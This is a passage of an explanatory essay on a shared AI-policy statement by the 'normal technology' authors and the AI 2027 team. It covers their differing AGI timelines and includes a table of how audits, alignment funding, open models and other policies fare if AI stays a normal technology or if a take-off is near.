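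A government could start on this substantial list now. But the signatories often want the same thing for different reasons, and that affects how much of it they want. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage AI even if alignment remains imperfect. The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. Both would fund alignment research, but a minister who agreed with the *AI 2027* team should give it a much larger share of the budget.

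The agreement also rests on the signatories' shared expectation that *strong AGI*, which can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, would probably not arrive before 2029. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until then. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median dates for its arrival were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027, a different milestone but one they think comes shortly before strong AGI. For them, the period that the common policies were meant to cover has become much shorter.

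| Decision | If AI is a normal technology | If a take-off is near | Does naming the worlds change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require audits and protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hire government experts on AI | Yes | Yes, at once | Only how many and how soon |
| Fund alignment research | Yes | Yes, as a priority | Only how much |
| Encourage open models | Yes, with care | Probably not | Yes |
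| Restrict who can build powerful AI | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Pay for two-year courses for clerks | Yes, if the skills stay useful | Hard to justify | Yes |

The signatories think the larger dispute still matters, despite their list. They end by calling for measurements that would show in advance which of the two futures is coming, and they were already working on some.

One reader of the statement described a case that such measurements would also have to cover. By 2027, AI might do 60 or 70 per cent of the work in AI research while people still supplied the new ideas. Research would speed up, but not uncontrollably. Audits and government experts would be as useful in this case as in the other two futures, but a minister could not use either of those futures to decide what to do about open models.
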